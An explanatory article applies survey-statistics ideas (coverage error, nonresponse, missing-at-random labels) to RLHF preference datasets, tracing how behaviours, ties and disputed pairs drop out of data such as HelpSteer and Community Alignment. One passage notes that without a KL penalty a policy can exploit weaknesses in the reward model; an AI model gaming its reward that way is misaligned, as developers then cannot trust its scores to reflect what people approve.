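# Coverage Error in Preference Datasets and the Unlearned Regions of a Reward Model

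## Preference data, reward models and survey error

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's response to a prompt. The score is a single number that estimates how much people would approve of the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that helped train InstructGPT (OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT) and many later assistants. People compare pairs of responses, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and further training makes the AI system more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

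Nobody can compare every response that an assistant might give, so a preference dataset covers some behaviours and misses others. The reward model still scores the missing ones. Survey statisticians face a similar problem. A pollster reaches only the people on some list, and the people who are not on it may think differently. Statisticians call the resulting mistake coverage error, and they have definitions for it and a short formula for its size. The definitions transfer to preference data fairly well, but the formula needs more care.

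### How a preference dataset comes about

Each example in a preference dataset starts with a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or the conversation so far. One or more AI models generate candidate responses to it. A labeller (usually a paid worker, sometimes an ordinary user or another AI model) picks the better of two candidates. The dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

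*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a guide for statisticians, uses an example from the public dataset PRISM. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer. A reward model can learn from this record that the long, correct answer beats the short, wrong one. The record does not show whether the long answer would also beat a plain "Cyril Ramaphosa", because the comparison did not include that response.

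Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the winner of a comparison is only better than the alternative shown, and that both responses may be wrong. Many interfaces also ask how strongly the labeller prefers one response, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a choice between the two responses before training.

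According to Lambert, practitioners generally assume that the best comparisons are on-policy, meaning that the responses being compared come from the model in training or a close relative of it. Models have different habits, so comparisons between another model's responses may have little bearing on the behaviour the developer wants to shape. Collecting fresh comparisons for each model is expensive. A small contract with a data vendor costs around 500,000 dollars and runs for about six weeks, and teams expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released its full human preference data and collection methods, so outsiders can seldom check which behaviours the labellers saw.

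### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two connect. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

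Here $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ is the loser, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Developers do this by minimising a loss over the $n$ comparisons in the dataset:

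$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

A pair adds about 0.13 to the sum if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. In the second case, training pushes the scores towards the labeller's order.

The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the pretrained part produces a list of features $\phi(x, y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\eta^\top \phi(x, y)$. For a model such as LLaMA 7B, the list has 4,096 numbers. The loss is then that of ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the winner's features and the loser's.

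The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in each pair, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it, and a score is meaningful only relative to another score. If the two responses in every pair have the same value for a feature, that feature also cancels out, and the comparisons don't determine its weight. The loss sums only over comparisons that somebody made.

### Training a policy on the scores

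The developer next adjusts the assistant so that its responses earn higher scores. At this stage researchers call the assistant a policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

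The first part is the average learned reward, over prompts from some distribution $\rho$ and over responses that the policy itself generates. The second part is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is typically the same model before this stage of training:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

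The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy shifts towards responses that the reference policy rarely gives. A response that has become 100 times as likely counts as log 100, about 4.6, in the average. The number $\tau$ sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a given amount of divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without improving.

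Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. They therefore inherit any gaps in those comparisons.

### The vocabulary of survey error

Suppose a pollster wants to know how the registered voters of a town will vote, and picks names from the telephone directory. The voters are the target population, the group that the result will describe. The directory is the sampling frame, the source of the sample. Voters with no listed number have no chance of being called, however many calls the pollster makes, and their absence from the frame is called undercoverage. Nonresponse occurs when the pollster calls voters who are listed, but they are out or hang up.

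Lepkowski, in *Non-observation error in household surveys in developing countries*, distinguishes undercoverage from nonresponse with the example of a villager who spends the week away at a temporary job. If the relative who lists the household for the interviewer forgets him, the survey has failed to cover him. If the relative lists him but he is away when the interviewer wants to speak to him, he is a nonrespondent. A survey organisation can count its nonrespondents, look up what the frame records about them and perhaps persuade them to take part. People outside the frame are much harder to detect, which Lepkowski gives as one reason why statisticians have studied nonresponse so much more than undercoverage.

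Undercoverage and nonresponse can be hard to tell apart in practice. Eckman and Kreuter, in *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff*, imagine a man over 65 who gets a call from a survey of people of retirement age. He does not want to take part and finds it easier to claim that he is ineligible than to refuse. The survey then records him as ineligible, although he is a nonrespondent who belongs to the target population.

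Both errors are part of total survey error, the framework statisticians use to list everything that can make a survey's result inaccurate. *Survey Quality* (Hansen, Benson and colleagues, 2016) divides it into two branches, representation and measurement. Representation includes coverage, sampling, nonresponse and the adjustments made afterwards. Measurement concerns whether the answers capture what the survey set out to learn. Mistakes in the labels, which Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analyse in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, are a different source of error and belong to the measurement branch.

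The representation terms have counterparts in preference data:

| Survey term | Poll of voters | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | All registered voters in the town | All the prompts and responses on which developers will rely on the reward model's scores |
| Sampling frame | The telephone directory | The prompts and responses that the collection procedure could have drawn |
| Undercoverage | Voters without a listed number | Prompts and responses in the target population that are missing from the frame |
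| Nonresponse | Listed voters who do not answer or who refuse | Comparisons that the procedure drew but that yielded no usable label, for example because the labeller skipped them |

The sampling frame is harder to define for a preference dataset than for a survey. A survey can use a directory, which anyone can check for a name, but nobody has a list of the responses that a language model could produce. The frame for a preference dataset is instead the procedure of sending particular prompts to particular models with particular settings. A language model also gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, so a response can be inside the frame in theory and outside it in practice. If a model shows some behaviour once in a billion responses, and the developer samples 200,000 responses, the expected number of examples is 0.0002. It seems sensible to treat that behaviour as uncovered,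 even though its probability is not zero.

### Missing labellers and missing behaviours

A preference dataset has two frames: the people who could have done the labelling and the behaviours they could have seen. Either frame can have gaps, and filling the gaps in one does not fill those in the other. A perfectly representative panel of citizens that compares only polite responses provides no evidence about how it would judge a threat.

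Work that applies survey methods to AI has mostly focused on the labellers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that collecting labels is much like running a web survey, and that machine-learning researchers should borrow from survey research, which has studied the same difficulties for decades. They start with accuracy, and suspect that labellers, like survey respondents, take shortcuts, skip instructions and let earlier questions influence later answers. They have some evidence from experiments on labelling tweets as hateful or offensive. In one, splitting the task over two screens led labellers to flag more tweets, and models trained on those labels performed better. In another study, labellers flagged tweets less often later in the sequence.

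Eckman and colleagues also discuss labeller bias, which arises when the traits that lead someone to take on a task also affect the labels they give. In their example, a keen cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes is more likely both to sign up to label photographs of violations and to see violations where others see none. InstructGPT's labellers were 22% Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, which does not match any obvious population of users. Eckman and colleagues propose recruiting more varied labellers, training labellers to judge more uniformly, or weighting the labels so that the mix of labellers resembles the population. They leave it to future work to test whether survey weights improve models. Finally, they propose that developers publish their instructions, the wording of their questions and information about their labellers, as many American polling firms have agreed to do.

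Eckman and colleagues say very little about how to choose the items that labellers see. The three main parts of their argument deal with the accuracy of labels, the make-up of the labelling workforce and documentation. They mention item selection only in passing, mainly when discussing active learning, in which an algorithm picks the items whose labels would be most useful for training the model. Even there, their concern is that the order in which the algorithm presents items could sway the labellers. The population they have in mind consists of people, and they leave open whether it should be the model's users or everyone the model affects.

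The other frame appears in later work. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, match undercoverage in surveys with "missing annotators" in labelling and add a separate entry for "missing instances". For a reward model, the missing instances are prompts and responses. This coverage problem would remain even if every labeller were careful, honest and perfectly representative.

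### The coverage bias formula

When a survey estimates an average, the damage from undercoverage has an exact size. Let a population have $N$ members, of whom the frame misses $U$. Write $\bar{Y}$ for the population mean of some quantity, $\bar{Y}_C$ for the mean among covered members and $\bar{Y}_U$ for the mean among uncovered ones. The population mean is a weighted average of the two groups:

$$\bar{Y} = \left(1 - \frac{U}{N}\right)\bar{Y}_C + \frac{U}{N}\,\bar{Y}_U$$

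A sample from the frame can only estimate $\bar{Y}_C$. Subtracting the population mean from the covered mean gives the coverage bias:

$$\bar{Y}_C - \bar{Y} = \frac{U}{N}\left(\bar{Y}_C - \bar{Y}_U\right)$$

Coverage bias is the uncovered share times the difference between the covered and uncovered means. Junker (2012), in *Quality in Surveys*, illustrates it with a telephone survey of monthly mortgage payments that uses landline numbers. Renters pay no mortgage and are more likely than homeowners to have only a cell phone, so the survey misses many of them and its average comes out too high. The number of interviews does not appear in the formula, so more calls to the same landlines would make the estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

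Now suppose the population is a collection of responses instead of households. The comparisons cover 98% of the responses, with an average true reward of 1, and miss 2%, with an average of −5. The mean over all the responses is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−5) = 0.88. The covered mean is 1, so the bias is 0.12, which equals the missed share, 0.02, times the gap of 6 between the two averages. A gap of 6 is large on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a labeller would choose a response worth 1 over one worth −5 about 399 times in 400, but missing the low-reward responses raises the mean by only 0.12.

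Telephone pollsters relied on this kind of arithmetic for years. According to *More on the Extent of Undercoverage in RDD Telephone Surveys* (2010), they believed that their standard frame missed only about 5% of telephone households, and reasoned that those households would have to be very different to do more than trivial harm. But as people gave up their landlines, the frame missed more of them, and by 2010 it left out every household that had only cell phones. *Multiple Sources of Nonobservation Error in Telephone Surveys* reports significant differences in means for the people whom the landline frame excluded, and for nonrespondents.

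The formula is hard to use. Lepkowski notes that in most surveys nobody knows the uncovered share or the difference in means, and that both can vary between subgroups and between questions. Coverage bias is therefore a property of a particular estimate, not of a survey as a whole. By the same reasoning, a preference dataset could be nearly unbiased for the average quality of cooking advice but badly biased for advice about medicines. This is an analogy, since neither Lepkowski nor Eckman and colleagues test the formula on preference data.

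### Where the analogy is weak

A survey of this kind estimates a mean, while a reward model estimates a function that gives a separate value for each prompt and response. Eckman and colleagues make the same point about labelling in general, where the aim is to predict labels for new items rather than estimate what proportion of items deserve a label. This sometimes helps, because a reward model may extrapolate correctly from labellers' comparisons to responses they never saw, whereas a pollster has no answer from an unlisted voter. A model fitted to comparisons that include insults in English might well give low scores to insults in Portuguese.

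When the extrapolation fails, a low average error can hide a large error on the missing responses. Suppose the reward model in the example above scores the missing 2% at 1, like everything else. Its average error is 0.12 over all responses but 6 on the missing ones, and a user who receives one of those gets a response 6 points worse than its score. For the same reason, a sample that mirrors the population, as pollsters want, may serve a reward model poorly. The 2026 course by Eckman and colleagues notes that surveys sample rare groups in proportion to their numbers, whereas machine learning oversamples them because a model needs enough examples of each kind to learn the difference.

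A poll also doesn't change its population, so the share of unlisted voters stays the same. In RLHF, the policy generates the responses that the reward model scores, and training makes high-scoring responses more common whether or not anyone compared them. If training raised the uncovered share from 2% to 50% and the two means stayed the same, the bias would rise from 0.12 to 3.

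## How behaviours drop out of a preference dataset

A behaviour can be lost at any step between the choice of prompts and the final training file. Early losses are undercoverage, and later ones are nonresponse. Few developers publish enough for outsiders to trace a dataset through every step. Nvidia has described its HelpSteer datasets in some detail, and other teams have documented single steps well enough to show what is lost there.

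### Choosing the prompts

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took the prompts for its 40,476 comparisons from two public collections of ChatGPT conversations. ShareGPT has about 90,000 conversations that users volunteered and ends in April 2023. WildChat has a million and ends in April 2024. The team sampled prompts by language, topic and complexity, but neither collection can contain a kind of request that people began making after it ended. The team also suspects that the multilingual prompts from ShareGPT are rather easy, because people may have given the weaker chatbots of the time simpler tasks.

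The team then removed prompts and responses with profanity, harmful or illegal content, stereotypes or personal information. There are good reasons not to publish such material, but a reward model trained only on what remains will have few examples, if any, of a labeller preferring a refusal to instructions for making a weapon. If the developer relies on the model's scores for such requests, the requests are part of the target population but missing from the frame.

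Preference datasets also commonly have little or no data in languages other than English. Anthropic's early HH-RLHF dataset has about 169,000 comparisons, all in English, and PRISM is 99% English. Nvidia's previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, left out coding and non-English prompts.

Sometimes developers write the exclusions down. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes how a team at Meta built the Community Alignment dataset. They had a language model write everyday prompts and told it to avoid mental and physical health, politics, hate speech, misinformation and human rights, among other topics. Labellers also wrote their own prompts about things that mattered to them, so these topics can still appear. But the team used the model-written prompts to measure how much people differ over the same responses, so the dataset will have much less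 of that evidence on health or politics, where one might expect people to differ a good deal.

### Generating the candidate responses

Each prompt in a preference dataset is paired with responses that some model gave. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and whose licences allowed commercial use. A developer who uses a reward model trained on this dataset with a newer system needs scores for responses that none of the 17 models would have written.

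Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that adding more models widens the range of responses less than one might hope, because the models resemble one another. In their example, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the models nearly always give secular answers, labellers never compare the two, so the dataset can't show who would have preferred which.

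To measure the mismatch, the team surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a pool of 60, on everyday matters such as travel, writing and personal advice, and picked a favourite among four short responses. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The team chose the other three by hand, two expressing opposite values and one balanced.

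Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced one 0.5, and the traditional or survival one 0, and each participant's score was the average of their choices. The results were similar across countries. In each one, scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four corners.

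The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive, and only 41% of the human scores fell within the models' range. The models varied somewhat more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

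The 41% figure excludes cases in which a participant picked the default Llama answer, because the team reasoned that including it would unbalance the options. Someone who was happy with the default therefore doesn't count as agreeing with the models on that prompt, which may make the gap look larger than it is. The participants were also judging answers to other people's questions.

Developers usually draw the candidate responses for a preference dataset independently, at a "temperature" that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. When the team drew four responses from a model in this way, the set contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time, averaged over the models. Changing the temperature didn't reliably increase the variety of values in the responses.

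Independent draws are an inefficient way to collect rare responses. If each draw had a 4% chance of producing a traditional response, four draws would include at least one with probability $1 - 0.96^4$, or about 15%. Raising that to 60% would take 23 draws per prompt, and labellers would have to read them all.

As a remedy, Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Instead of prompting a model with the same question four times, they prompt it once for four responses that represent diverse values, so it can take its earlier responses into account as it writes the later ones. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%. The instruction mentioned neither, so the models evidently could already write such responses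 but did not by default.

The team next tested whether the wider candidate sets change what a model learns. They took the prompts from PRISM and made three datasets: one with independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, one with PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one with negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3 70B alone. GPT-4o played a labeller who always prefers one particular value. The team trained models on each dataset and measured how often the trained model's response expressed that value more than the original model's did, so that 50% means no change. With direct preference optimisation on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the win rates were:

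| Value the simulated labeller prefers | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The labeller in the first row consistently preferred traditional responses, but a model trained on the labeller's choices from the first dataset learned nothing from them. Negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of four training methods, two model sizes and four values. In the exception, the team only showed the small model examples of survival-oriented choices in its prompt, and the responses from 21 models worked better.

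This is good evidence that a narrow set of candidates can prevent learning even when every label is correct. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested it on only two dimensions of values. They also used the same GPT-4o judge to supply the labels and grade the results. Asking for diverse values may not bring out other missing behaviours, such as a subtle error in a medical answer. The remedy also conflicts somewhat with the advice to collect on-policy data, since it adds responses that the model seldom gives on its own.

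Meta used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 labellers in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, labellers chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response.

### Forming the pairs

When each prompt has many candidate responses, often only a small fraction of the possible pairs can be labelled, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automated way of building preference datasets, used 65 models to answer each prompt. This gives 65 × 64 / 2 = 2,080 possible pairs per prompt, too many to label. The developers therefore grouped the responses into five clusters of similar texts and kept the response nearest the centre of each, except in GPT-4's cluster, where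 they always kept GPT-4's response. The five remaining responses form ten pairs, less than half a percent of the 2,080.

Clustering preserves the broad differences between responses that the similarity software can detect. It is likely to lose responses that look typical except for one dangerous sentence, and odd responses at the edge of a cluster. If a policy might later drift towards the odd responses, clustering has discarded the comparisons that would have been most useful.

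Other pairing rules leave different gaps. Lambert describes how UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four responses per prompt, paired the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, so it never compares two of the lower-scoring responses with each other. The preference data for both HelpSteer3-Preference and Llama 3 pairs responses from two different models, which makes a clear difference between the responses more likely. During policy training, however, the reward model has to rank many responses from the same policy, which may differ in much smaller ways.

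According to Lambert, when labellers give a preference at every turn of a conversation, the conversation normally continues from the response they chose, so the dataset omits what would have followed the rejected one. If a labeller rejects a response that gives in to a user's false claim, the dataset will have no example of the assistant recovering from that mistake later in the conversation. A deployed assistant will sometimes need to do this.

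### Robot data without failures

Bad behaviour is harder to collect from robots than from language models, because a robot that fails may spill or break something or injure someone. In a position paper, *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that the lack of failures in training data seriously harms reward models for robots. Such a model takes a video of a robot and an instruction as input, and scores how well the robot is doing from moment to moment. Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, because developers collect them for robots to imitate and so filter out failed attempts. Companies that operate robots have plenty of recorded failures but release few of them.

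The researchers tested three reward models on RoboArena, a benchmark in which people run several robot control systems on the same task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. ReWind is trained on a large collection of expert demonstrations. GVL uses GPT-5, a general-purpose model, to assess the video. Dopamine is an image-and-text model further trained on estimates of task progress. For each pair of attempts that the human evaluator scored differently, the researchers checked whether the reward model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluator. Random guessing would match the evaluator half the time.

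The models ordered 72% to 77% of the pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects to a new position and for pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, where the worst model did barely better than chance.

Some of the mistakes are easy to see in individual videos. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, but all three models still gave it high scores. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising.

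ReWind's training target helps explain the rising scores. For frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the target is $t/T$, so the correct score is 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. When every demonstration succeeds, being later in the video always means being closer to success. ReWind also trains on artificial failures, made by shuffling or altering successful recordings and given a target of zero, but a rearranged recording of a successful pour doesn't show spilled nuts.

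Tian, Wu and Bajcsy then gave GVL examples of failure without retraining it. Written descriptions of what can go wrong made almost no difference. Descriptions with videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. On pouring and tool use, GVL improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for each moment of the failure. The examples came from the benchmark used for the test, and the researchers chose the scores using that benchmark's human preferences, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

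Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue that even if GPT-5 saw countless accidents in its training data, general footage of accidents doesn't show which robot behaviours people would penalise. GVL's poor results on tool use are consistent with this. The three researchers also argue that people can judge these attempts without the force and touch signals that a camera can't record. Estimating the reward model's uncertainty is not an easy substitute for collecting failures, because it is hard to work out from successes alone how often the model rewards failures.

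These experiments don't show how much of the error comes from missing failures, because the harder tasks also involve subtler differences and nobody trained the same model with and without failures. Still, the rising scores during a spill are what one would expect from a model trained only on successes. Developers of language models can get examples of failure more easily, since they can generate bad responses at will and even search for ones that a reward model scores too highly.

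### Skipped and tied comparisons

After a pair reaches a labeller, the remaining losses come from nonresponse. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five labellers to judge each pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. Labellers could also answer that neither response was valid, which was meant for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless. Fewer than 10% of the pairs had under three usable labels, because labellers had chosen that option or skipped a pair they could not judge well.

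Wang, Zeng and colleagues applied a stricter rule to HelpSteer3-Preference, removing a pair if even one labeller said that neither response was valid. Such rules leave fewer pairs of bad responses in the dataset. Those pairs would still have been informative, because the Bradley-Terry model needs only a relative judgement and one bad answer can be much worse than another. For example, one might get a date wrong while the other invents a drug dose. The dataset also loses difficult proofs in particular if labellers skip the ones they can't follow.

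When both candidate responses have major problems, a developer can sometimes still use the case by having labellers edit one of them. Meta did this when collecting preferences on how Llama 3 uses tools such as search engines, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The conversation then continued from the edited message.

Ties are a larger loss. Early practice kept them. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short clips of an AI system's behaviour and could say that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers excluded the incomparable pairs but recorded a tie as half a preference for each side. If $d$ is the difference between the two rewards, a tied pair adds

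$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

to the loss, and this is smallest when $d = 0$. A tie therefore pulls the two scores together. If two responses differ only in length and people find them equally good, the tie is evidence that length does not matter. When the developer drops the pair, that evidence goes with it.

Many later datasets have no ties because labellers can't report them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that annotation guidelines typically rule them out. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out the tie option so that labellers would look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice. But when the team averaged the labels for each pair and rounded to a whole number, 22% of the pairs still came out tied, with a score of zero, and the team excluded them as too uncertain. For HelpSteer3-Preference,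 Nvidia released the zero-score pairs but didn't train its reward models on them.

Dropping ties also distorts the comparisons that remain. Suppose 30% of labellers prefer response A, 10% prefer B and 60% see no difference. If the developer counts each tie as half a vote for each side, A wins 60% of the votes, which gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining votes and the gap becomes log 3, or about 1.1, so a mild preference looks fairly strong. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forcing labellers to choose also causes errors, because a reward model trained on forced choices will misjudge how strong people's preferences are if they really regard some pairs as tied.

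Researchers continue to discard pairs that show no clear preference. The experiments in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) use four preference datasets and discard every evenly split pair, although the method is designed to handle disagreement. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that practical methods still discard incomparable pairs. For Llama 3, Meta went further and trained only on pairs in which the labeller had called one response "better" or "significantly better".

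Such rules discard more data as models improve. Meta collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, with later batches using responses from better versions of the model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the share of pairs that labellers called negligibly different or were unsure about rose sharply over the batches. A developer who discarded near-ties from such a dataset would lose the most from the latest batches, whose responses are closest to what the current model writes.

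Labellers can also drop out of a dataset. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had trouble keeping people over 55 in the Community Alignment project because many struggled with the software and needed help over video calls. In Italy, only 9% of the labellers were over 55. The team ran a second round of collection for underrepresented groups and identified a more balanced subset of labellers in each country.

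### Filtering out disagreement

Many developers treat disagreement between people labelling the same pair as a sign of careless work. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. If four labellers gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be discarded. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. Together with the exclusion of zero scores, it removed about 30%, leaving 7,118 pairs.

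Agreement between labellers looked much better after filtering because the filters had removed much of the disagreement. The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.49 for the raw labels, 0.84 after the first filter and 0.88 after the second. A reader who saw only the last figure might overestimate how much people agree about which response is better.

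Some of that disagreement was surely error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how much by examining the individual labels, including those for pairs left out of the published version of HelpSteer2. Even after they excluded cases in which everyone's preference was slight, labellers disagreed about which response was better in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, another dataset. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the reasons for disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

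Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting, taste and ambiguous prompts were also common factors. Hallucinations and other errors, which one labeller might notice and another miss, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt. In MultiPref, a fifth were about which of two refusals was better. The researchers had to use judgement to classify the disagreements and agreed with one another only moderately well, but the results are evidence against the idea that disagreement is mostly noise.

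Filtering for agreement therefore removes more comparisons on some subjects than on others. It will keep most comparisons between a right and a wrong answer to a factual question, and lose many between a blunt refusal and a gentle one. Keeping the disputed pairs doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on every individual label, and those models still favoured one response about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

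### When the missing labels matter most

How much harm a missing label does depends on why it is missing. Write $R = 1$ if a comparison yields a usable label and $c$ for the choice that the labeller makes, or would have made. Statisticians call the labels missing at random if

$$P(R = 1 \mid x, y_1, y_2, c) = P(R = 1 \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

for a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. The name is a little misleading, because the chance of losing a label may still vary widely between comparisons. It may depend on anything in the prompt and the responses, such as their length or topic. What it may not depend on, once one knows these, is the preference itself. If it does, the labels are missing not at random.

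In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, 900 show common behaviours and 100 show rare ones. Labellers return usable labels for 80% of the common pairs and 30% of the rare ones. That leaves 720 common pairs and 30 rare ones, so the rare share falls from 10% to 4%. The overall response rate is 75%, which looks healthy, so a developer who checked only that number would not notice the drop in rare pairs.

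If the 70 lost rare pairs are missing at random, the 30 that remain are a fair sample of the original 100. The developer has less evidence about rare behaviours than planned, but the evidence is unbiased, and giving each rare pair more weight can restore the balance. If labellers instead skipped a rare pair whenever one of the responses upset them, the remaining 30 are the inoffensive ones, and giving them more weight would make the reward model more confident in what it learned from a misleading sample.

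In several of the practices above, whether a label goes missing depends on the preference itself. Developers who drop ties or filter for disagreement remove pairs because of their labels, and "neither response is valid" is a judgement about quality. In these cases, though, the developer has seen the labels and could restore them, as Nvidia allows others to do by publishing its zero-score pairs. When a labeller skips a pair, there is no label to restore, and the developer has to guess whether the labeller was tired, confused or disgusted.

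### Feedback from chatbot users

Paid labellers answer most of what they see, but most chatbot users don't. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some occasionally ask the user to choose between two responses. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put the share of users willing to give such feedback at 1% to 3%, and add that those who do often hold extreme opinions. A pollster would find a 2% response rate alarming, particularly if the respondents were mostly people with extreme opinions.

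Users also reveal their opinions in conversation, by thanking the assistant, correcting it or asking again. Wang, Li and colleagues worked with WildFeedback, a dataset of 88,920 WildChat conversations. Its creators used GPT-4 to find signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in users' messages. Users showed dissatisfaction in about 12% of the conversations and satisfaction in 5%. In most of the rest, they showed neither.

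Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because satisfied users rarely say so, while dissatisfied ones complain and ask for changes. If so, whether a user leaves a rating depends on whether they liked the response. Suppose 1,000 people receive a response and 700 of them like it. If 1% of those who like it and 3% of those who dislike it leave a rating, the developer receives 7 positive and 9 negative ratings. The ratings are 56% negative, but only 30% of the users disliked the response. As with the landline survey, a larger sample would not correct the bias.

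The same ratings could also come from a population in which 56% of users dislike the response and everyone is equally likely to press a button. We can't tell which explanation is right from the ratings alone. The WildFeedback figures have the same weakness. They are consistent with happy users keeping quiet, but also with a chatbot that annoyed people more often than it pleased them. GPT-4's labels are a further source of error, since it learned what dissatisfaction looks like from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Methods that correct for selective feedback, such as CausalRM, need some account of who responds and why.

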